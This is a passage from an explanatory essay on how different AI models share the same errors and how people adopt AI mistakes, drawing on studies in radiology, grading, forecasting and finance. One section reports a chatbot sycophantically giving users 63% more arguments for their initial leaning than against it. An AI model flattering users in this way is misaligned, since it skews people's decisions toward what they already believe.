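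Kohli's approach is more informative for a group of human reviewers, because a shared AI does the most damage when it omits hazards that people would have found. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes another comparison with people, in which three AI models and two dermatologists assessed 656 images of skin lesions. On darker skin, the models succeeded or failed together more often than the baseline predicted, while on lighter skin they did so slightly less often. The dermatologists' results showed no such disparity.

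### Measurements on newer models

The models in Kim and colleagues' and Spiro's studies are now old, and the newest model in Kohli's dates from 2025. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems wrong (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that all 67 would be wrong on only 2.3% of the problems.

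Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails. In the two groups below, for example, each member is wrong on half of all cases, and any two members are both wrong on a quarter, as they would be if their errors were independent.

| Who is wrong | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% of cases | Never |
| Exactly one member | Never | 75%, equally divided among the three |
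| Exactly two members | 75%, equally divided among the three pairs | Never |
| All three | Never | 25% |

The systems in Group A never all miss the same case, while those in Group B all do in one case out of four, but checking only pairs of systems would show no difference between the groups.

Whether all models fail on the same question also depends on the question's format. Chen tested 52 models on 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, every model failed on the same 10 (12.7%). With enough models, at least one will usually pick the right option by luck, but models can seldom guess the answer to an open question. People mostly ask chatbots open questions, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often all the systems they might consult would fail.

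When every model misses a question, the answer key may be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and some of their agreement came from flaws in the test. Chen's 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, so a few bad answers in the key would change it noticeably. Chen's automatic marking may also have rejected some correct answers, because it gave the best model 83.6% on the mathematics problems, which is surprisingly low for models of this generation.

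Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, to study why errors overlap more in some pairs of models than in others. This comparison partly controls for question difficulty. Every pair faced the same questions, so a question that is hard for all models cannot by itself explain the differences between pairs.

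Tieman and Markou first collected the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts that had nothing to do with the tests. They measured how similarly two models write with a file-compression program, which shrinks two texts more when they are compressed together if the texts share patterns. They then removed the part of this similarity that came from the length of the replies and the characters in them. On ten sets of test questions, models that wrote more differently gave the same wrong answers less often, even after accounting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was a modest −0.22. But if the shared errors came only from the questions, similarity in replies to unrelated prompts would not predict them.

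*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests still newer models on 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues report that multiple models from different providers fail both of the tasks shown as examples, and that 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception. Such failures are hard to explain by how difficult the tasks are for people. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model.

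The exam's headline results, however, measure how consistently each model performs, not how often two models fail the same task. A starting task was also kept only if at least one of five models had failed it, so overlap on this exam would be a poor guide to overlap in everyday work. The studies by Chen and by Tieman and Markou measure overlap, but they predate GPT-6.2 Astra. Better models may have fewer joint errors even if their remaining errors are more alike, because two systems cannot both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is. The five best models on Humanity's First Exam were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

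### What makes the systems alike?

Spiro suggests that different AI systems make the same mistakes because of similarities in their training data, tuning and architecture. Tieman and Markou add distillation, in which developers train one model on the output of another. Neither study separates these causes.

Comparisons between companies suggest that models share many mistakes even when they come from different developers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by about 8. But pairs with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time, compared with the 13% expected from random picks. Among 15 models that Chen tested on a mixture of subjects, the mean error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. When Zinner grouped models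 by their pattern of failures, the groups had almost no relation to who developed the models.

Most of the overlap therefore comes from something that extends across companies. Training on the same public web pages could explain it, but so could similar tuning or hard questions. To separate the effects of data and tuning, researchers would need to train models that differ in only one of them, and none of these studies did so. Company names can also be a poor guide to what two models have in common. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

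Systems that search the web may also make the same mistakes because they retrieve the same misleading page. This cannot explain the results from Kim and colleagues, Spiro or Kohli, whose models answered without searching. But it could add to the overlap in errors when people use systems that search the web at work.

Zinner gave several systems either the same false evidence or separate pieces of false evidence, while keeping the questions and the overall amount of error the same. In an older panel of nine systems, shared evidence modestly increased joint failures, though the data were thin. In a newer panel of six, the result was compatible with no effect, but the panel answered only 100 questions, too few to rule one out. In a separate test, severely conflicting instructions had a much larger effect, making joint failures about 4.3 times as common.

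## Why do people adopt an AI system's mistakes?

People adopt an AI system's mistakes because its output affects where they look and what they believe before they examine the evidence, and because checking the output takes time and usually finds no errors. Sometimes they accept a wrong suggestion or overlook a problem the AI did not mention. Overlooking problems is the greater danger for a group whose job is to raise warnings. But people also reject good advice from AI, so an AI error does not necessarily mislead everyone who sees it.

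### How an AI error becomes a human one

At the plant, the engineer starts with the two-page summary. If it mentions corrosion described on page 40 of the file, the engineer may turn to that page, but nothing in the summary points to the failed valve test on page 212. AI is often useful because it directs attention. In a study reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 12 radiologists read the mammograms (breast X-rays) of 150 women. With AI support, they spent more time on regions that contained real lesions and detected cancer more accurately. This influence on attention does harm when the AI marks the wrong regions or none.

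The summary also gives the engineer an answer before they have formed their own. People may stay close to such an answer even when they can see that it is wrong. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) showed this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or to an AI system.

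When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave grades that were on average 1.4 points from the fair one. The AI label widened this gap by about 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between teachers. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no detectable difference (the gap was 1.9 points with the human label and 1.8 with the AI label). Most of the error was therefore not due to the AI label. The experiment cannot show how much of the error came from seeing a proposed grade, because no group graded the exercise without one.

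In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes the difference between harsh and generous grades to people taking strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. Consistent with this, teachers who rated the AI grader as more able changed its harsh grades less. But they gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

An AI answer can also make people more confident. ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident* describes an experiment by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, who asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. When AI advice was available, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The researchers had chosen questions that AI models usually get wrong, and a model that usually failed them, Step 3.5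 Flash. The fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of the effect of ordinary AI advice, which is right far more often.

The experiment's drop in people's willingness to admit that they did not know matters more for warnings. It fell from 44% to 3%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Financial incentives raised it only to 8%, and accuracy to 16%. NeuronFeed's *AI advice eliminates human willingness to say I don't know* reports that the effect occurred whether people asked for the advice or it simply appeared on the screen. At the plant, recognizing that they did not know the answer would lead a reviewer to check the file.

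Once people have an answer they feel sure of, they have little reason to keep looking, and even contrary evidence may not change their minds. In experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, an AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. Physicians treated these patients and saw results that contradicted the classification. Digital Health Insights reports that they still judged the treatment by the AI's categories, even in an experiment where the treatment had no effect. They were no better at noticing the error than laypeople had been in an earlier study.

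### Following a wrong suggestion

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known measurement of how far experts follow wrong suggestions. In the study, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table are from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

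| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not compared reading with AI to reading without it. These figures therefore do not show that the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 80% of the time without AI. Correct suggestions presumably raised the figures in the first column, just as wrong ones lowered those in the second.

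The model of joint misses used for the plant can separate the two effects. Suppose a radiologist follows the suggestion with probability *a* and otherwise judges independently, with probability *q* of being right. The radiologist is then right with probability a + (1 − a)q when the suggestion is right and (1 − a)q when it is wrong, so the difference between the two probabilities is *a*. If both sets of images were equally hard, the inexperienced radiologists followed the suggestion about 60% of the time and would have been right on about 49% of the images without it. For the very experienced radiologists, the figures are 37% and 72%.

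On these estimates, the inexperienced radiologists would have been right on 62% of the 40 images with the suggestions and 49% without them, even though 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The very experienced radiologists would have done about equally well either way. People can therefore adopt many of an AI's mistakes and still gain from using it, though a group may not. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* found that automation bias improved the results of single readers but worsened results where several readers were involved.

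The experiment probably exaggerates how much harm wrong suggestions do in hospitals. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers in the experiment.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) found that experience protected readers more fully. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls, on 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with a commercial AI system and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the AI had flagged at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm. Each group of three radiologists rated these false alarms 30 times with the AI and 30 times without it.

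| Radiologists | Ratings of "certainly not present" without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (3) | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced (3) | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced (3) | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

With only three people in each group, the study is too small to show that experts are immune. The difference from the mammography experiment may also come from the task. A specialist can look at a flagged bulge and decide whether it is an aneurysm, but cannot check a suggested BI-RADS category as directly. Sánchez proposes that AI helps most when its output points to something a doctor can easily check, though no study has tested this. The AI did help the inexperienced radiologists, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

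People may also act on an AI's suggestion without believing it. Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A colleague who saw only the request for another scan might mistake the request for a second expert opinion.

### Overlooking what the AI leaves out

For a group that is supposed to raise warnings, omissions are more dangerous than false alarms, because a reviewer can examine a false alarm and dismiss it. If the plant's summary wrongly reports a faulty valve, someone will inspect the valve and find it sound. But if the summary omits a real fault, nobody has a reason to look for it.

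Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how an AI system's mistakes affected 10 readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases that it flagged. For the missed cancers, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They did better with the AI on the healthy cases that it flagged, correctly clearing a median of 39% instead of 21%.

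If readers took the lack of an AI alert as an all-clear 45% of the time and otherwise read as before, the share of cancers they found among those the AI missed would fall from 71% to 39%. With three readers who erred independently, about 2% of these cancers would be missed by all three if each reader found 71%, and about 23% if each found 39%.

The study is small, and every reader used the AI in the second round. Taib and colleagues found that readers missed more cancers and cleared more healthy cases in that round, which would also happen if they had simply become more inclined to call a case normal by then. Eye-tracking gives some support to the idea that the AI changed how they searched. On the cancers that the AI missed, their gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. This difference is probably too small to explain the whole fall in detection.

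AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no AI marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. Unmarked images may have seemed safe to pass quickly, although heavily marked images may also be harder to read. The researchers advise developers to prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms.

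Many of the radiologists in the aneurysm study believed that a commercial product must have been designed to miss very little, and they showed little concern about what it might overlook. The study tested only false alarms, so its reassuring result for experts does not apply to aneurysms that the AI misses.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also give an AI's mistake too much weight because they treat its opinion as separate from their own. Suppose a radiologist puts a patient's chance of pneumonia at 10%, the rate among similar patients, then raises it to 40% after seeing a shadow on the chest X-ray. An AI detects the same shadow on the same X-ray and also reports 40%. If the AI has used no other information, the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 40%.

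A radiologist who treats the AI's report as separate evidence will raise the estimate much further, an error called correlation neglect. Going from 10% to 40% is a sixfold increase in the odds, from 1:9 to 2:3. Applying the same increase again gives odds of 4:1, or 80%. If the shadow is harmless, it has misled both the radiologist and the AI, and the radiologist takes their agreement as confirmation.

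Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for this error in an experiment with 227 radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probability estimates, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the answers of a panel of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average.

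The average combined two opposite effects. The AI's estimates helped when they were close to zero, meaning that disease was very unlikely, and did harm when they were in the uncertain middle range. Correlation neglect can explain this. If the radiologist and the AI both rate disease as very unlikely, double counting makes the radiologist surer of a conclusion that is usually right. If both estimates are uncertain, as in the pneumonia example, double counting can turn a doubtful case into a confident error.

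Clinical history did improve accuracy, which suggests that the radiologists could use new information. The evidence for correlation neglect is indirect. Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how people might combine the two opinions, and in the best-fitting model, people treated the opinions as independent. The researchers also found that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight. By their analysis, the radiologists would still have done better with AI if this had been their only mistake, so underweighting cannot explain why the AI made some readings worse.

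Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out mathematically when correlation neglect does more harm than the AI's information does good. In their model, the world contains many small clues, of which the person sees some and the AI sees some. The *overlap*, *o*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Let *p* be the precision of what the person knows without the AI, where precision is 1 divided by the expected squared error, and let *q* be the precision of the AI's information. The person knows how accurate the AI is but treats all its clues as new. The expected squared error is then:

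without AI: 1/p

with AI: 1/(p + q) + 2oq/(p + q)²

The first term of the second formula is the error the person would have if all the AI's clues were new, and the second term is the error added by the overlap. Setting the two errors equal shows that the AI helps only if q > p(2o − 1). If fewer than half of the AI's clues are already familiar, the right-hand side is negative and any AI helps. If more than half are familiar, a weak enough AI increases the person's error.

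For a person with a precision of 2 and an overlap of 70%, the error without AI is 0.5. An AI with a precision of 0.4 raises it to 0.514, while one with a precision of 1 lowers it to 0.489. The model thus predicts the most harm when a weak system repeats what an expert already knows. No one has yet tested the model directly, and measuring the overlap in a real workplace would be difficult.

### Ignoring good advice

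The radiologists' underweighting of the AI is part of a wider pattern. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Moehring about this finding and a second experiment, in which human fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. The fact-checkers sometimes overrode the AI even when it put the probability at 95%. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. Moehring attributes this mainly to overconfidence in their own information, whereas the radiologists assessed their own information fairly accurately but undervalued the AI's.

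Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or asked the model poor questions.

Ignoring good AI advice is less likely than adopting bad advice to make a group share the same errors. A safety officer who disregards a sound AI summary and relies on personal judgement may miss hazards that the summary lists, but a colleague who trusts the summary may catch them. This protection is weaker if everyone overrides the AI for the same reason, such as a belief common in their profession.

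### What decides which error prevails

The mammography and aneurysm studies both found that expertise helps people resist wrong suggestions, but the screening readers still missed cancers that the AI had missed, despite their long experience. Familiarity with technology may not help either. In the grading experiment, the AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though the differences between these groups and the others were uncertain. Sánchez also describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Wrong advice from a language model still made their reasoning worse, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect.

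People's beliefs about the AI also matter. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings make people less likely to take on a system's bias. The order of work may matter too. The radiologists in the aneurysm study were told to look at the AI's marks before the scan itself, and some organisations reverse this by asking people for their own judgement first.

The effect of time pressure is harder to assess because none of these experiments isolated it. Goulas and colleagues note that pressure and fatigue could make people either rely more on an AI or judge more independently. Greater reliance seems more likely at the plant, where the summary is meant to save time and a reviewer in a hurry cannot read 300 pages. In the aneurysm study, AI cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds, and a busy department would probably come to depend on the time saved.

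Following a reliable AI system is sensible and can save lives. Sánchez cites a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. But reliability also makes checking less rewarding. If checking a file takes three hours and an AI system's summaries omit a serious hazard in one file out of 10, a reviewer will find an omission every 30 hours on average. If the rate is one file out of 200, finding an omission will take an average of 600 hours. Few people would keep checking for that long, and reviewers who have all had the same good experience with a system may stop at about the same time.

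## Do people who use the same AI end up making the same mistakes?

People who use the same AI don't always make the same mistakes. In the most direct test so far, the mistakes of medical trainees who used the same AI system overlapped less than those of trainees who worked without it. But financial analysts who share data sources, a close parallel to sharing an AI, do make errors that are more alike.

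A good test needs many people to judge the same cases. The researchers must know the right answers to tell shared mistakes from correct agreement. They also need a comparable group without AI, because people's errors overlap anyway when some cases are hard for everyone. Few studies meet all these conditions. Most instead measure how similar people's ideas or choices are, which is easier.

### Two experiments with medical trainees

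*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a large teaching hospital in China with 576 trainees who were new to reading scans. After a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on 10 real cases, the trainees judged whether growths on 30 lung scans were benign or malignant. Examination after surgery had confirmed that half were malignant. The benign ones had not changed significantly in three years.

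The AI system outlined each growth, estimated the probability of cancer and listed measurements such as volume. If estimates of 50% or more count as predictions of cancer, the system was right on 25 of the 30 scans. In Study 1, the researchers randomly divided 336 trainees into four groups of 84. One group had the AI during the workshop, one had it while judging the 30 scans, one had it both times and one never had it.

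The researchers measured overlap in errors by counting, for each scan a trainee got wrong, how many others in the same group also got it wrong. They averaged these counts for each trainee, then across the group. The average for the group without AI was 47.1, so when one member misjudged a scan, about 47 of the other 83 typically did too.

This score falls when people make fewer errors, even if the errors have no common cause. If errors were independent and all scans equally hard, the expected score would be 83 times the group's error rate, or 26.7 for the group without AI. That group's error correlation is therefore roughly (47.1 − 26.7) / (83 − 26.7), or 0.36.

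| AI available | Individual accuracy | Common-error score | Score expected by chance | Approximate error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 47.1 | 26.7 | 0.36 |
| Training only | 71.0% | 41.3 | 24.1 | 0.29 |
| Task only | 75.5% | 25.7 | 20.3 | 0.09 |
| Both | 81.3% | 21.2 | 15.5 | 0.08 |

Fewer errors therefore explain only part of the fall in the group that had AI during the task. Without AI, the score was about 1.8 times the chance level. At the same ratio, this group would have scored about 36, but it scored 25.7. For the group that had AI only in training, the same calculation gives 42.5, close to the actual 41.3, so most of that smaller fall comes from fewer errors.

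### What happened to majority votes

He and colleagues also simulated committees of three by taking every possible trio within each group and comparing the accuracy of its majority vote with the accuracy expected if the three people's errors had been independent. The trainees never met as committees, so the results leave out any effect of discussion.

| AI available | Majority of three | If errors were independent | Shortfall | Cancers one trainee missed | Cancers the majority missed |
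|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points | 21% | 18% |
| Training only | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points | 25% | 23% |
| Task only | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 points | 29% | 22% |
| Both | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points | 17% | 9% |

Using AI during the task more than halved the shortfall. Using AI only in training increased it, even though the common-error score fell slightly. The two measures can move in opposite directions because the score is based on pairs of people, and pairwise results do not determine how three people vote together. He et al. put more weight on the shortfall and conclude that training with AI makes trainees reason more alike.

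The published results do not include how often all three members of a committee were wrong, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. The chance that at least two of three people are wrong equals three times the chance that both members of a given pair are wrong, minus twice the chance that all three are. This implies that all three were wrong on about 13% of scans without AI and about 3% with AI during the task. If their errors had been independent, the rates would have been 3.3% and 1.5%.

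The results for cancers are less reassuring. Trainees who had AI only during the task raised far fewer false alarms but missed more cancers, and so did their committees. The committees missed more because each member missed more, not because the members' misses overlapped more. If the trainees had missed cancers independently, their committees would have missed about 21%, almost the same as the actual 22%. Trainees who had AI both times missed fewer cancers than those who never had it, although for individuals the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

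### Why might AI have reduced the overlap?

The trainees without AI had all heard the same lecture, watched the same instructor and had equally little experience. They also tended to make the same mistake, calling about 43% of the benign growths malignant. With AI during the task, this fell to about 20%. The AI reduced an error that many of them had been making together. As the model of joint misses suggests, a shared source does less harm to a group whose errors already overlap.

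The trainees also didn't copy the AI's mistakes very often. Those who had AI only during the task disagreed with it 67% of the time when it was wrong and 23% of the time when it was right. Because there were only two possible answers, their error rate was 33% on the scans the AI got wrong and 23% on the others. If they had all copied the AI, they would all have been wrong on the same five scans and right on the other 25.

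The method used earlier for the mammography experiment gives an estimate that these trainees followed the AI about 10% of the time, compared with about 60% for the inexperienced radiologists in that experiment. The estimate assumes that the scans the AI got wrong were as hard as the rest. But the trainees may have found those scans easier, or the AI may have put the probability of cancer near 50% on them, which would give the trainees a reason to look again.

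The conditions also favoured independent thinking. The researchers told trainees that the AI could be wrong and gave cash prizes to the top 3%. Most importantly, trainees could see the whole scan beside the AI's estimate, whereas a reviewer at the plant who has read only the summary cannot notice that it conflicts with page 212. The results therefore apply more to people who see the original evidence and an AI opinion than to those who see only the AI's account of the evidence.

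Study 2 tested whether the benefit lasts after people stop using the AI. Of 240 new trainees, 80 used it for the first 15 scans and judged the last 15 without it. On those last 15, they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never used AI. Their common-error score was 18.4, compared with 31.9 for the trainees who had never used it. Their majority votes were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the other group, and the shortfall from independence was 2.6 points instead of 5.2.

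Here, though, errors and the common-error score both fell by a little over 40%, so the score stayed at nearly twice the chance level. The approximate error correlation still fell, from 0.23 to 0.12. So it depends on the measure whether the overlap shrank by more than the number of errors.

A third group of 80 saw a simpler version of the AI during the workshop only. Its members were right 82.4% of the time on the last 15 scans, but their majority votes were 5.8 points less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent. This shortfall was slightly larger than that of the group without AI. In both studies, using AI only in training made individuals more accurate but did not make their errors more independent.

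All of these results come from one AI system, beginners and a small set of scans. In Study 1, the AI was wrong on only five scans. The statistical tests show that the results would probably hold for other trainees reading the same scans, but they don't show how much the results would change with other scans.

### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Spiro compared AI models with one another and also looked for signs that their errors had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus. The site combines its users' forecasts into a crowd forecast, which is roughly their median. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, Spiro compared the last crowd forecast before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023.

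The crowd had tended to move towards the forecasts that AI models gave. But people and models can both move towards the truth as evidence comes in, so Spiro separated the two influences with a regression:

change in crowd forecast = β₀ + β₁(outcome − earlier crowd forecast) + β₂(models' forecast − earlier crowd forecast)

The coefficient β₂ measures how strongly the models' forecast pulled the crowd's forecast, beyond the crowd's movement towards the truth. Spiro estimated it at 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. At that estimate, if the models' forecast was 50 percentage points above the crowd's, the crowd would have moved about 1 point towards it. The interval ranges from about 1 point away to nearly 4 points towards it. Spiro therefore did not detect a pull, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as its estimate. Spiro calculates that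 a study would need about 500 questions to have a good chance of detecting one.

The timing weakens the test further. By the start of February 2023, forecasters had had ChatGPT for only about two months, and Spiro's three models, which produced the AI forecasts, did not yet exist. Metaculus users also had little reason to defer to an AI, since their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models. And a median barely moves if only a minority of forecasters copy an AI.

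In another study, Spiro asked whether people and models overestimate the same kinds of events. For each of five subjects, such as technology and health, Spiro averaged how far forecasts were above or below the outcomes. Before ChatGPT, people's average errors across subjects correlated strongly with the models' (0.87). Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what one would expect if people had absorbed the models' errors. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data, so the main danger is that an AI confirms mistakes people already make.

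A correlation across five subjects is weak evidence for this, though it is plausible. The later period had only 60 questions, six of them about health, and the change could easily have been due to chance. The measure also has the same flaw as Spiro's comparison of models, because human and AI errors are both calculated from the outcome.

### Similar ideas and similar choices

There is more evidence that AI makes people's ideas alike. In an experiment on short stories, cited in the LessWrong essay *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI made individual writers more creative but reduced the variety of what they wrote as a group. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), cited in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), found that ChatGPT reduced the diversity of ideas in brainstorming.

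People can have similar ideas without making the same mistake. A story has no correct answer, and if ten engineers all propose the same sound repair for a valve, none of them has made an error. Variety matters more when the task is to think of what might go wrong. If ten people ask the same chatbot for possible causes of a leak and all get much the same list, a cause missing from the list may occur to none of them.

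AI advice can also bring people's choices closer together. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, while others decided without one.

The chatbot tended to flatter, and gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the average choices of people with opposite leanings moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the flattery to push the two sides further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to flatter more, the choices converged less, but they still ended up no further apart than without AI.

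Some of this convergence was probably toward the truth. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, and choices converged more when it mentioned a number close to that answer. But a chatbot that gave everyone the same wrong number might make their choices converge just as much. The reported results do not separate out cases where the chatbot was wrong, so they cannot show how often people converged on its mistakes.

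### Investors during outages and bans

When an AI service unexpectedly stops working, researchers can compare what people do with and without it. Koziatek (2025), in *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors*, describes such a study by the accounting professor Xiumin Martin and colleagues. They had ChatGPT rate the tone of companies' conference calls about their earnings. Soon after ChatGPT's release, the trades of retail investors (people investing their own money) began to follow these ratings, and during outages the link almost disappeared. The investors seem to have been using the same source, but it was not necessarily misleading them. ChatGPT's ratings predicted future share returns better than a specialised AI tool that many institutions use.

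*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) looked for shared mistakes more directly by comparing trading in 2,340 US stocks during 21 ChatGPT outages with trading at the same times on the five previous trading days. During outages, retail investors made 6.3% fewer trades, and trading volumes suggested they disagreed more about what shares were worth. Share prices also moved together less. The strongest common pattern across the market explained 11% of price movements during outages and 17% at other times.

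Xiaoxue He examined later prices to test whether investors were moving together towards the truth or away from it. A price change based on good information should last, while an overreaction should reverse. Price movements that followed heavy retail selling tended to reverse within days when ChatGPT was available, and less so during outages. This suggests a shared mistake, but the evidence is thin. The difference was only marginally significant after three days and not significant after five. Buying showed no such pattern. The data also do not show which investors used ChatGPT or what answers they received.

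*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues) found that during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. According to *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian analysts' forecasts also became less accurate and relied more on industry-wide information. Taking away a shared AI may therefore not make people independent of each other, because they may fall back on another source they share.

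However, AI does not always improve analysts' forecasts. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu studied the 2023 launch of an AI platform by the data company FactSet. Analysts who adopted it used 40% more distinct sources in their reports, but their forecast errors rose by 59%. Like the findings from Italy, these results measure analysts' accuracy, not whether they were wrong about the same companies.

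### Analysts who share data sources

The clearest evidence that a shared source can make professionals' errors more alike comes from research on financial data services, not AI. In *The Influence of Financial Data Subscriptions on Analyst Research*, Coleman, Dyer and Lang (2025) examined nearly 600,000 reports written by analysts at 285 brokerages between 2008 and 2017. The reports name their data sources, so the researchers could infer which services each brokerage subscribed to. They could also compare the analysts' forecasts with the earnings that companies later announced.

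Analysts with more subscriptions made more accurate forecasts. But the more subscriptions two analysts shared, the more likely they were to err in the same direction and by a similar amount. The average forecast for a company, which investors use as a benchmark, became more accurate when the analysts covering it had more subscriptions and less accurate when those subscriptions overlapped.

Coleman and colleagues compared pairs of analysts forecasting the same company's earnings in the same year, so a surprise that affected every analyst cannot explain why some pairs made more similar errors than others. Brokerages choose their own subscriptions, so those with similar subscriptions might be alike in other ways. The researchers therefore also looked at analysts who had changed jobs. The similarity between two analysts' forecasts depended on how much their current employers' subscriptions overlapped,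 not on how much their former employers' did.

The lung-scan results may differ from the analysts' because the trainees were less independent to begin with. The trainees had all learned from the same lecture and workshop, while two analysts picked at random from different brokerages typically shared only about 2% of their sources. The analysts therefore had much more independence to lose. Experienced reviewers who each have their own contacts and ways of checking a file are probably more like the analysts. If they all start to rely on one AI system, their errors could become more alike, even though the trainees' errors did not.

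## How does a shared error get past escalation and warning procedures?

Most warning and escalation procedures start only when somebody notices a problem or two people disagree. People who rely on the same faulty source may notice nothing and agree with one another. The procedure then doesn't start, even if everyone follows it correctly.

### From a sign to a decision

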